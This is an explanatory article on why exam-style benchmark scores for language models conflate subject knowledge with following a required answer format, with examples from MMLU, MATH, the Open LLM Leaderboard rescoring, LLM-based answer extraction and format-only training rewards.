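# Why exam benchmarks do not isolate mechanical instruction following in language models

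## What does an exam score record about a language model?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Many of the best-known benchmarks are exams, which are sets of questions with known answers, written for human examinations or modelled on them. The result is a single accuracy figure, the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Developers quote these figures when they release a model, and leaderboards use them to rank models.

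Nearly every developer has reported a score on MMLU, the exam introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Its 15,908 four-option questions, which students gathered from freely available sources, cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. By 2024 the leading models were scoring 86 or 87% on it, so *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder successor with 12,032 questions, most with ten options, which the model works through step by step before it answers. MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), has 12,500 problems from high school competitions and gives no options, so the model has to produce the answer itself.

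Professional examinations are also used as benchmarks. The Multistate Bar Examination, taken by aspiring lawyers in much of the United States, has 200 multiple-choice questions and counts for half the total score in jurisdictions that use the Uniform Bar Examination. *Thomson* (2026) uses 608 four-option questions of this kind and reports plain accuracy. The usual medical benchmark is MedQA-USMLE, which has 1,273 test questions from the US licensing examination. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models on it in September 2026. Scores ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%, against a human pass mark of 60%.

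Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that the standard set-up records only whether the model selected the correct choice, not how it did so. The model may have reasoned its way to the answer or remembered the question from its training data. Scoring also depends on a program first finding the model's choice in the text it produced.

### One question, from prompt to mark

Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, the documentation of a freely available version of the exam, includes the question "The constellation … is a bright W-shaped constellation in the northern sky", with the options Centaurus, Cygnus, Cassiopeia and Cepheus. The right answer is option C, Cassiopeia. A format instruction above the question requires the whole reply to take the form "ANSWER: $LETTER", where the letter is A, B, C or D. The model can write at most 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. A program looks for the letter in that output,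 a step called answer extraction, and compares it with the key. A match earns one mark, anything else earns zero, and the score is the average over all the questions.

A model that writes "ANSWER: C" gets the mark. A model that writes "The W-shaped constellation in the northern sky is Cassiopeia" gets no mark, even though its answer is correct. A model that starts by considering Centaurus will reach the 16-token limit before it gives an answer.

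Capable models can lose marks for the format of their answers. On a sample of 200 questions, Inspect Evals lists 84% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 36% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025. Blind guessing among four options gets about 25%, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score of zero. According to the documentation, Gemini 3 Pro talked through the problems instead of giving a bare letter, and the scoring program marked that as wrong. Its run also timed out after a hundred-odd questions, so the zero rests on a smaller sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 36% to 54.5% when the prompt opened with five worked examples. Five examples can hardly have taught it much anatomy or law, so most of the gain presumably came from seeing what an answer should look like. The sample answers read "Answer: D", which does not quite follow the instruction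 they illustrate.

MMLU was originally scored from the model's probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens A, B, C and D after the word "Answer:" and took the most probable letter as its choice. This always produced a valid letter, so a model could not lose marks for the form of its answer. But companies that sell access to models often withhold those probabilities. For this reason, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) marked the generated text instead. Claude 3 replied to the standard prompt in complete sentences, so Mai and Liang added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." Sampling the letter, usually with no worked examples, is now the common practice, according to *Lecture 12* of RLHF Book's course on how developers train and test models. The form of the answer therefore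 began to affect the score as a side effect of the change in scoring method.

Other versions of the exams extract the answer differently. EvalScope, another testing toolkit, lets the model think step by step on MMLU and prescribes a format only for the last line. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues search the output for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and if both searches fail, their program picks an option at random. A model that always chose the right answer but never stated it in either form would therefore score about 10% on a ten-option exam. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more lenient extraction method for the same questions, which tries six patterns in order of priority. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues take whatever the model has put inside a typesetting command that draws a box, and treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. *Same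 Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) reports a much stricter program that accepts "The answer is X." but misses the same sentence with the letter in parentheses, which is how most models write it.

### What "mechanical" means here

A constraint is an instruction about how to answer a question, such as "Reply with the letter only". Mechanical instruction following means carrying out a constraint that requires no subject knowledge and that a simple program can check. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) adds such constraints to exam questions, for example by telling the model to print the text of the correct option in capitals. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses no exam question and tells the model to print the word "good" in capitals.

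One sample question in the original MMLU paper is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The answer is 76, not the tempting 75, because both ends count. Finding it takes a little reasoning and arithmetic. Writing "B", the letter of that option, on the last line takes neither, so even someone who can't work out the answer can follow the format instruction.

Mechanical instruction following can't be perfectly separated from other abilities. Murthy and colleagues also ask for the correct answer spelled backwards. Reversing the letters needs no subject knowledge and a program can easily check the result, but it takes some skill for a model that handles text in chunks of several letters. Failing to reverse "Cassiopeia" is therefore different from ignoring a request for capitals. Most exam constraints don't raise this problem, since they only require a letter in a certain place.

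Steerability is much broader than mechanical instruction following. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel et al., 2025) uses the word for how reliably a model satisfies a wide range of specific user goals, and these goals come in degrees. A user who wants a text a little longer and harder to read can get one that is far too long, or one that has also turned formal for no reason, and the paper measures how far the result is from the request. An instruction to write in capitals is simpler because the output is either in capitals throughout or it isn't. Mechanical instruction following is the simplest part of steerability, so a model could do it flawlessly and still be hard to steer.

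### Two ways to fail, one zero

The constellation question has two things to get right. Content correctness is giving the right answer, in whatever form. Format compliance is giving the answer in the form the prompt specified, whether or not it is right. Each can hold without the other, which leaves four kinds of response:

| | In the required form | Not in the required form |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "ANSWER: C" | "That would be Cassiopeia." |
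| **Wrong answer** | "ANSWER: D" | "That would be Cepheus." |

Strict scoring gives credit only when the answer is right and in the required form, so it credits the top left cell and gives the other three zero. Lenient scoring accepts a right answer in any recognisable form, so it credits the whole top row. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the strict score as the official one, then applies a lenient reading to the failures to estimate which were wrong answers and which were problems of form. Murthy and colleagues sort errors in a similar way and note that a single response can have both kinds of error, as the one about Cepheus does.

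How much can the lumping hide? Imagine two models. Model A gives the right answer on 90% of questions and complies with the format on 70%. Model B is the reverse, right on 70% and compliant on 90%. Suppose for now that correctness and compliance are independent, meaning that a model is no more likely to slip on the form when it gets the answer wrong. Then each model's strict score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Out of 100 questions:

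| | Right, compliant | Right, not compliant | Wrong, compliant | Wrong, not compliant | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 63 | 27 | 7 | 3 | 63% | 90% |
| Model B | 63 | 7 | 27 | 3 | 63% | 70% |

A and B tie under strict scoring, but A scores 20 points higher under lenient scoring. Someone who needs a knowledgeable assistant and will read the answers personally should strongly prefer A, but the tied strict scores give no reason to do so. The strict scores also don't show how to improve the models, because A needs help with the form of its answers and B needs to learn more, yet each is recorded as losing 37 marks.

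The independence assumption was only a convenience, and there is no particular reason to believe it. A model might ramble on the questions it finds hard, so that its wrong answers and its non-compliant ones coincide. Or it might talk at length when it has worked out the answer and give a bare letter when it is guessing, so that they fall on different questions. Model A has 10 wrong answers and 30 non-compliant ones per 100. If all 10 wrong answers are among the 30, it scores 70%. If none of them are, it scores 60%. Depending on the overlap, the strict score can be anywhere from 60% to 70% with no change in the model's knowledge or compliance. In general, if *c* is the share of right answers and *f* the share of compliant ones, the strict score lies between *c* + *f* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *c* and *f*. Model B has the same limits, so either model could beat the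 other by ten points.

By the same formula, if a model's strict score is 63%, its share of right answers could be anything from 63% to 100%. The lower the score, the wider this range, and a score of zero, like Gemini 3 Pro's, is compatible with any amount of knowledge. If the best MedQA-USMLE result had come from strict scoring, correctness and compliance would each have to be at least 94.7%, so this particular ambiguity is close to harmless for the strongest models on the easiest exams. It remains on harder material. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistics olympiad for models, a more careful reading of the same outputs raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

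Lenient scoring can only recognise an answer that appears in the output, so it can't help the model that the 16-token limit interrupted halfway through Centaurus. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), in which a change of scoring rule reorders twelve models, rightly notes that the strict score is the relevant one for anybody who feeds outputs into an automated pipeline. But that score measures knowledge and instruction following together, and people misread it when they treat it as a measurement of either one alone.

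Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks and names instruction following as one of the general abilities that can confound a result. It found that 21.1% of the benchmarks require structured output such as JSON, a data format for programs, which can itself be difficult for models. That figure probably understates how common format requirements are, because the review separately counts the 40.0% of benchmarks that use multiple choice, which also prescribes the form of the answer.

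### Thousands of questions, one instruction

A score of 100% under strict scoring is unambiguous, because the model must have got every answer right and put it in the required form. Such a score is excellent evidence of what the model knows, but poor evidence of whether it follows instructions, because the exam tests only one instruction, the one about the form of the answer.

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses MMLU results for 4,272 models on 13,232 questions. All the questions used the same prompt layout, with five worked examples and four options. Bean and colleagues suggest treating benchmark questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. On that view, MMLU samples subject matter widely but samples only one constraint.

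Evidence suggests that a model which reliably puts a letter after "ANSWER:" will not necessarily avoid commas or stay under fifty words when a user asks. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test built on 25 types of checkable constraint, of which "answer with one of the following options" is just one. Even those 25 were too few to show how well models follow other constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) added 58 new constraints and found that models with high scores on the old ones did far worse on the new. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an openly released model, fell from 82.4 to 28.9. Some of that drop is due to difficulty, since Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints (one requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences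 to questions). But a gap of more than 50 points is hard to reconcile with a single general skill that any one constraint would reveal.

An exam score is even weaker evidence of instruction following if the exam's one constraint is also the one that models have practised most. Developers who care about MMLU scores have good reason to make sure their models handle the MMLU format. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested models on the same questions with different option labels. Microsoft's larger and smaller Phi-3 models both dropped to nearly 0% accuracy with the new labels, which the paper attributes to a bias towards certain layouts left by instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses). These are small models from 2024 and stronger ones may well do better, but a conventional exam would not have revealed the weakness because it never changes the labels. The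 study also reports label fidelity, the share of responses that use a permitted label, whether or not the answer is right. This is the total of the left-hand column in the table of four responses, and anyone who marks generated text in an exam could publish it with almost no extra work.

### Was the model trying to answer?

The discussion so far has assumed that the model's output is an attempt to answer the question. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that this assumption is unwarranted for base models, which have been through pretraining only. A base model has learned to continue text in a statistically likely way but has not been trained to do what users ask. Good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the errors, so a base model given a question and the word "Answer:" may correctly continue the text with "C. The answer is incorrect because...".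 A marking program compares the C with the key and records a mistake, and someone reading the score concludes that the model cannot solve the problem.

If it is unclear whether a model was trying to produce a correct answer, a wrong answer gives no information about what the model can do. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound. This problem comes before the problem of form, and reading the probabilities of A, B, C and D does not remove it, because doing so returns a letter whether or not the model was trying to answer correctly.

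Right answers can also mislead, as an experiment in the same paper shows. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and another 7,600 in which the second premise was "Sam made dinner" instead. Most of the models completed both sets the same way, by finding the name that had appeared only once and repeating it with the words that followed. In this example, that method produces the valid conclusion "Sam made dinner" for the original prompt and the fallacy "Ann had lunch" for the altered one. On an exam made up entirely of valid arguments, these models would have appeared to reason logically.

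Chan and colleagues recommend instruction tuning because it trains a model to treat the prompt as a request and fulfil it. A wrong answer from a tuned model is then much better evidence that the model lacks the ability. This seems right, so their argument does not fully apply to the chat models on today's leaderboards. But tuning is only a partial remedy. Gemini 3 Pro is a tuned model and was plainly trying to answer, yet its talkative responses scored 0%.

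Chan and colleagues accept that base models' scores often predict how good the models will be after tuning, so the scores must reflect something real. But they doubt that anyone can tell how much of the improvement after tuning is better reasoning and how much is better instruction following. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), for example, a small open model called Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 on the study's benchmark before further training. Spot checks showed it reasoning correctly to the right answer and then leaving out the final line beginning "ANSWER:", which the marking program required on 167 of the 200 tasks. Training that only taught the model to write that line would have looked like a large improvement in reasoning.

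## How far do scores move when only the reading of the answer changes?

Scores can change by almost 80 percentage points when researchers mark a model's saved outputs again with a different program. What the model knew and how it phrased its answers stay the same, so the change comes from the marking alone.

### Ways to find an answer

Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. This method removes format compliance from the score, but it also leaves out any working the model would have written before answering. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on five open reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. On MMLU, these models scored 3.7 to 11.8 points higher when they reasoned in text and a program extracted the answer than when a program compared probabilities.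 The probability method therefore understates their ability, probably by more than these figures show, because extraction misses some right answers.

Strict pattern matching accepts one form of words, such as "The answer is C", and leaves the confound at full strength.

Lenient extraction tries a series of patterns, from the most explicit to the vaguest. Math-Verify, a widely used free tool from Hugging Face, does this for mathematics. According to *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), it looks first for an explicit closing phrase ("Final answer is 3. I hope"), then for a plain "final answer is 3" or a boxed 3, then for "answer: 3", then for "answer is 3", and finally for a bare "3". It then tidies the notation and passes the result to SymPy, a software library for algebra, so that it can compare two answers mathematically rather than as strings of characters.

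Lenient extraction penalizes form less, but it adds a new kind of error, because the program may extract text that the model did not give as its answer. One rule that Jo and colleagues tried takes the last single capital letter in the output. On one question it extracted a "C" that was a unit of measurement in the text of an option. Questions that ask which statement is *not* correct cause similar problems, since a program searching for the word "correct" may extract an option that the model had just rejected.

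A second language model can read the answer instead. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses one only when pattern matching fails. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) has GPT-4o mini read every response to a multiple-choice question and uses the pattern search result only if the model returns nothing. Neither order is obviously better, because a false match stands when the patterns go first, and a misreading can override an explicit answer when the model does.

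Some scoring programs, such as MMLU-Pro's, guess at random when they can't extract an answer. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) describes this as the standard fallback for multiple-choice benchmarks. It reduces the penalty for bad form without checking whether the model knew the answer, because every unreadable response gets the same chance as a blind guess. The two imaginary models that tied at 63% under strict scoring show the effect. Model A gave 30 unreadable responses per 100 and Model B gave 10. With four options, random guessing adds 7.5 marks to A and 2.5 to B, so A now leads by 70.5% to 65.5%. A does know more, but its lead comes only from having more unreadable responses, and it would have gained the same 7.5 marks if all 30 had been wrong.

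Nowak and colleagues drop the letters from multiple-choice options. They put a dash in front of every option, ask the model for the full text of its choice, and use a small language model to find the option closest in meaning to what it wrote. They tested this on 1,000 nonsense questions made of random words, each with a "correct" answer chosen at random, so guessing would score about 25%. With lettered options and five worked examples, some models scored above 95% because they had picked up a pattern in the example answers and applied it to the test question. Under the new method, each model's typical score fell by 12.5 to 52 points. The method changes the prompt as well as the marking, so the whole drop can't be attributed to how the answers were read. But the experiment does show that the lettered format can also inflate scores.

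### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-known case of rescoring comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. One of its tests, MATH-Hard, used the 1,324 problems at the highest difficulty level of the MATH benchmark. The prompt began with five worked examples, and a model had to end its solution as they did, with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The marking program looked for those words, converted the answer into a SymPy expression and compared it with the key.

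In September 2024, SandInTheDunes started a thread on the leaderboard's forum, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, reporting a large gap in mathematics scores between Alibaba's instruction-tuned model and its base version. The maintainers replied that the tuned model gave good answers in a different format from the one in the examples. They penalised this deliberately, arguing that a good model should be able to follow a template because users need it to, for instance to produce more data in a layout they have shown it. They added that the rule exposes models that have overfitted to one format. SandInTheDunes had argued instead that real users care whether the answer is good.

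The following month ChuckMcSneed, in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, asked about the same low score. This time the maintainers said the test assessed both mathematical ability and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. They conceded that the approach had limitations and said they were considering a looser format to focus on "true mathematical capabilities".

Their defence has some merit, because copying a demonstrated layout is a useful skill and a strict score does depend on it. But the leaderboard presented the result as a mathematics score, and readers could not tell whether a model lacked that skill or mathematical ability. The low scores weren't good evidence about instruction following either. The format appeared only in the examples, so a model that put its answer in a box had not disobeyed any stated instruction. The maintainers themselves blamed the problem on too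 much instruction tuning, which would be an unlikely cause of a failure to follow instructions.

In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted to its Open LLM Leaderboard, using a new program to read their math answers (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). On average, a model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in boxes, where the old program could not find them. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed drastically, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. In the overall ranking, which combined several tests, the top four did not change, but many other models climbed 200 places or more.

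It would be a mistake to treat the 4.66 points as the price of ignoring the format. The old program failed at three different stages, and models were to blame at only one of them:

| Stage that failed | Example | Had the model used the required sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "So it's 1/9" | No |
| Converting it into mathematics | "The final answer is 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0. I hope it is correct." | Yes, but the program read the answer as 0 |
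| Comparing it with the key | 0.333333 where the key has 1/3 | Yes, or there would have been nothing to compare |

A model that copied the closing sentence word for word could still score zero because the program mishandled an equation. The maintainers' defence doesn't cover such cases, because learning from examples would not have helped.

Hugging Face did not break down the average by cause, but its explanations of particular changes suggest different causes. DeepSeek's gain was mostly a matter of format, because it came largely from boxed answers. The biggest rises by subject were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93). Hugging Face attributes these to answers in the form of sets and matrices, so they mostly reflect faults in the program's mathematics.

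### One set of outputs, three scorers

A later experiment separates the two causes. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a post from May 2026, scores saved outputs from two released Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in three ways. The models were instructed to end with a line containing "Answer:" followed by the answer. The strict scorer looks for that line, tidies some of the notation, and compares the answer with the key character by character. The second scorer does the same but also accepts a boxed answer if the line is missing. The third, Math-Verify, accepts boxed answers and checks whether the answer is mathematically equivalent to the key.

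| Model and exam | Required line only | Boxes accepted too | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and AIME is an American competition for strong high school students. The 8-billion-parameter model gains 59.6 points on MATH-500 when the scorer accepts boxed answers. Those points come from correct answers that lacked the required last line. Unlike the Open LLM Leaderboard's prompts, this one stated the requirement explicitly, so the gain is a fairly accurate count of failures to follow a very easy instruction, though the scorer's pattern may also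 have rejected a few answers that nearly matched the required format. The post attributes the failures to training, where Qwen3 learned to put its final answer in a box. It often still did so when told to do something else.

The other 18.2 points come from the stricter programs treating equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as different. The AIME rows support this explanation, because every AIME answer is a whole number and can hardly be written another way. On those rows, switching to Math-Verify adds at most 3.3 points, while accepting boxed answers adds more than 60.

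Math-Verify can also accept answers it should reject. One of the pairs the post counts as rescued has (x − 1)² in the answer key and x² − 2x + 1 in the model's box. The two are equal, but if the problem had been to factorise x² − 2x + 1, the model would have got the mark for repeating the question. Some mathematics problems require an answer in a particular form, and a program that checks only for equality can't identify them.

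The gap on MATH-500 is large even with the long chain of thought switched off. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters this way, using the same "Answer:" instruction. The models scored 20 to more than 40 points lower than Qwen's developers had reported.

Changing how answers are extracted can also change how models rank. Jo and colleagues applied five extraction rules to MMLU responses from three Qwen3 models and two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Under the strictest rule, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 came first, ahead of the 32-billion and 14-billion versions. A broader version of the rule, which also recognised phrases such as "X is the answer", put the 14-billion version first and the 8-billion version third. Someone who saw only one of these rankings could have been confident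 but wrong about the value of a larger model.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, all five models scored 3.3% or less under the strict rule. Under a rule that matched the answer format recommended for Qwen3, Qwen3-32B scored 93.5%, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored only 54.8%. Under a looser rule, the DeepSeek model rose to 69.2% while Qwen3-32B fell to 33.3%. The same rule can be lenient towards one model's way of writing answers and harsh towards another's, so a comparison under a single rule partly measures how closely each model's answers match the format the rule was written for.

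### Letting a model do the reading

In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative to the pattern matching that most toolkits then used to extract answers. They trained small language models solely to find the final answer in another model's output. Each model receives the question, the output and the permitted answers, and returns one of those answers or "No valid answer". On tasks outside its training data, a version with 500 million parameters extracted the answer correctly 93.42% of the time, compared with 74.38% for the best pattern-based toolkit.

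Yu and colleagues also showed that the toolkits could disagree widely. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3% on GSM8K with one toolkit, 77.0% with another and 2.2% with a third. It scored 80.2% with xFinder, so the first toolkit's patterns were good enough in this case. Yu and colleagues justify xFinder with the opposite of the leaderboard maintainers' argument. They think it is unreasonable to mark a response wrong merely because it doesn't address the question as instructed, since these exams are meant to measure knowledge and reasoning.

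*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared several marking methods with human judgements on multiple-choice questions and found that xFinder extracted answers from outputs that contained no valid one. So although pattern matching tends to understate what a model knows, using a lenient model to extract answers can overstate it.

Jo and colleagues use the examined model to extract its own answer. They give it the question and its full response, add the word "Answer:", and take the short reply as its final choice. On MMLU this raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each model, and it put the three Qwen3 models in order of size. They count the new order in the method's favour, but this seems weak support, since an exam is meant to test whether the larger model is better. In a more convincing check, they hand-labelled 300 responses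 on which the method and the extraction rule disagreed, and the regenerated answers matched the labels far more often.

Swapping the model that reads the responses helps show whether it is extracting the answer or solving the question again. Qwen3-32B's responses scored 86.9% with Gemma-3-1b, a tiny model, as the reader and 87.1% with Qwen3-32B itself. Gemma-3-1b could hardly have worked out those answers itself, so it must have been reading them. The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest model tested, scored 68.8% with that model as the reader and 72.5% with Qwen3-8B, probably because Qwen3-8B supplied some answers of its own. This is possible because up to 6.8% of the responses ran out of tokens before the reasoning was finished, and the method returns an answer for those too.

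Using a model to judge whether an answer matches the key can produce much larger errors. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Jo and colleagues had several models grade the same responses from Qwen3-32B. The share marked correct was 3.1% with Qwen3-32B as the judge and 93.9% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Human checks on a sample showed that the first judge rejected nearly every answer and the second accepted nearly every answer. These were small open models, and stronger judges should do better, but a model that replaces pattern matching still needs to be checked against human readings first.

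### Training gains that were gains in format

A marking rule can distort claims about progress as well as comparisons between models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a program rewards the attempts it marks correct. If the program requires a particular format, learning that format increases the model's reward and raises its exam score, whether or not its mathematics has improved.

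In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. Most of these papers gave the starting model a score well below those reported by its developer or by independent tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. They argue that correct formats, better answer extraction, recommended sampling settings and a few worked examples could have produced the same improvement without training.

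The comparison uses published numbers from different set-ups, because the trained models had not been released. A better set-up might have raised the scores both before and after training, leaving the gain intact. The comparison therefore shows that the claimed gains are unreliable, but not that they are false.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately bad, and tested it on MATH-500. Rewards for correct answers raised its score by 28.8 points, rewards for format alone by 16.4, and random rewards by 21.4. A follow-up by the same team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported a 19.4% rise without any training, from using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt. Placeholder text can't teach a model mathematics, so the starting score must have been far below what the model could already do.

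Some of the strange gains on MATH-500 may come from recall of problems in the training data, as well as from format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the closely related Qwen2.5-7B, given the first 40% of a MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest of the question word for word and then solve it, while Llama3.1-8B could not. *Spurious Rewards* also found that the bad rewards that work for Qwen often fail to help other model families, which fits this explanation.

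Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested the effect of format more directly and on more models. They trained each model twice, once with a reward for correct answers and once with a reward for any answer in valid mathematical form, right or wrong. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics exams. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the gain from the format reward as a share of the gain from the correctness reward.

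| Model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

One of the exams has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the average by more than a point and small differences mean little. Still, a reward that ignores correctness clearly gives between roughly half and all of the benefit of one that checks it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on format alone kept pace with training on correctness for about 15 steps, which produced about 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format reward stopped helping.

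That 85% of the improvement may include more than cosmetic changes. Xin and colleagues report that responses also became shorter and less repetitive in those first steps, and a model that stops rambling and finishes its solution may get more problems right under any scoring rule. They describe the training as activating ability the model already had, and format is only part of that.

More recent work finds a much smaller role for format. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) sorts errors on MATH-500 into faulty reasoning and correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer. Before training, 26.6% of responses had reasoning errors and 1.8% had format errors, leaving 71.6% correct. Training on mathematics with checkable answers raised accuracy to 79.8%. Reasoning errors fell by 7.0 points and format errors by 1.2, so format accounts for about a seventh of the gain. The starting model already gave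 nearly all its answers in the right form, so it had much less to learn about format than DeepSeek-Math-7B, which began at 0.3%.

A practical control is to train a model on format alone, since only gains beyond that control's are evidence of better reasoning. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) includes this control for a method that rewards a model for confidence in its answers. The method usually beat the format reward, but in some cases it did no better or slightly worse.

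Even a lenient scorer can misjudge the effect of training if the training changes how a model writes. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly, which cut its average response on MATH-500 from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050, and compared its accuracy before and after using the three scorers described above. Accuracy rose by 66.4 points with the strict scorer and by 7.6 with the one that accepts boxes, but fell by 3.4 with Math-Verify.

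Most of the fall came from how the answers were read. After training, the model often wrote just the "Answer:" line that the prompt had requested, with no box. Math-Verify's default settings can find a number there but miss a word, a letter or some kinds of expression, so the model lost marks for following the prompt. Accepting the "Answer:" line as well recovered 3.2 points and left the trained model within about a point of where it had started. Training had made the model briefer and much better at following the format instruction, but had barely changed its mathematics.

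### What a lenient score leaves out

Some researchers deliberately count unreadable answers as wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks, and uses it to test 15 open models in English and Korean. The prompt asked for the final answer in a box. In the original scoring, a response got zero if the program could not extract an answer from it, on the grounds that such failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test.

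Google's small Gemma-3-4B shows the effect of that policy. Extraction failed on 13.33% of its English responses and 97.99% of its Korean ones, although the instruction was the same in both languages. Better extraction rules for Korean reduced the failure rate to 1.14%, so nearly all of the failed Korean responses had contained an answer that a more lenient program could find. The original Korean score was therefore nearly worthless as a measure of what the model knows.

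The change made little difference for most of the other models. The rankings before and after rescoring had a correlation of 0.99, so rescoring doesn't always cause the upheaval seen on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The effect depends on how many of the listed models tend to answer in ways that the scoring program can't handle. The researchers also read 160 of the responses that still failed, and only two contained a valid answer. The others gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or never answered, so their zeros are hard to dispute.

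The new rules gave a much better estimate of Gemma-3-4B's knowledge, but its score no longer reflected a formatting failure. The model put its answer in a box in about 2% of its Korean responses, while Qwen3-14B did so in 99.89%. That failure matters to anyone planning to use Gemma-3-4B in Korean software that depends on a fixed output format. The strict score mixed it with lack of knowledge, and the lenient score leaves it out, so it is visible only in a separate table of boxed-answer rates. The better a scoring program is at finding right answers in any form, the more its accuracy figure reflects knowledge rather than whether the model followed the instruction.

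## Do professional examinations separate knowledge from format?

Examining boards rarely face the formatting problem that distorted the Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics scores. In a multiple-choice exam, candidates fill in spaces on a machine-read sheet, which has no room for a boxed answer or an explanation. Candidates are also well prepared. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, point out that most US jurisdictions require at least seven years of higher education before the bar examination, and that most candidates then spend weeks or months on a preparation course. These courses review the law and teach candidates how to answer the exam's questions.

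Examination boards can assume that candidates will follow the answer format. Candidates occasionally skip a row on the answer sheet, but nearly all lost marks come from wrong answers. Because compliance is close to 100%, even a score that penalizes format errors measures little except whether the answers are correct.

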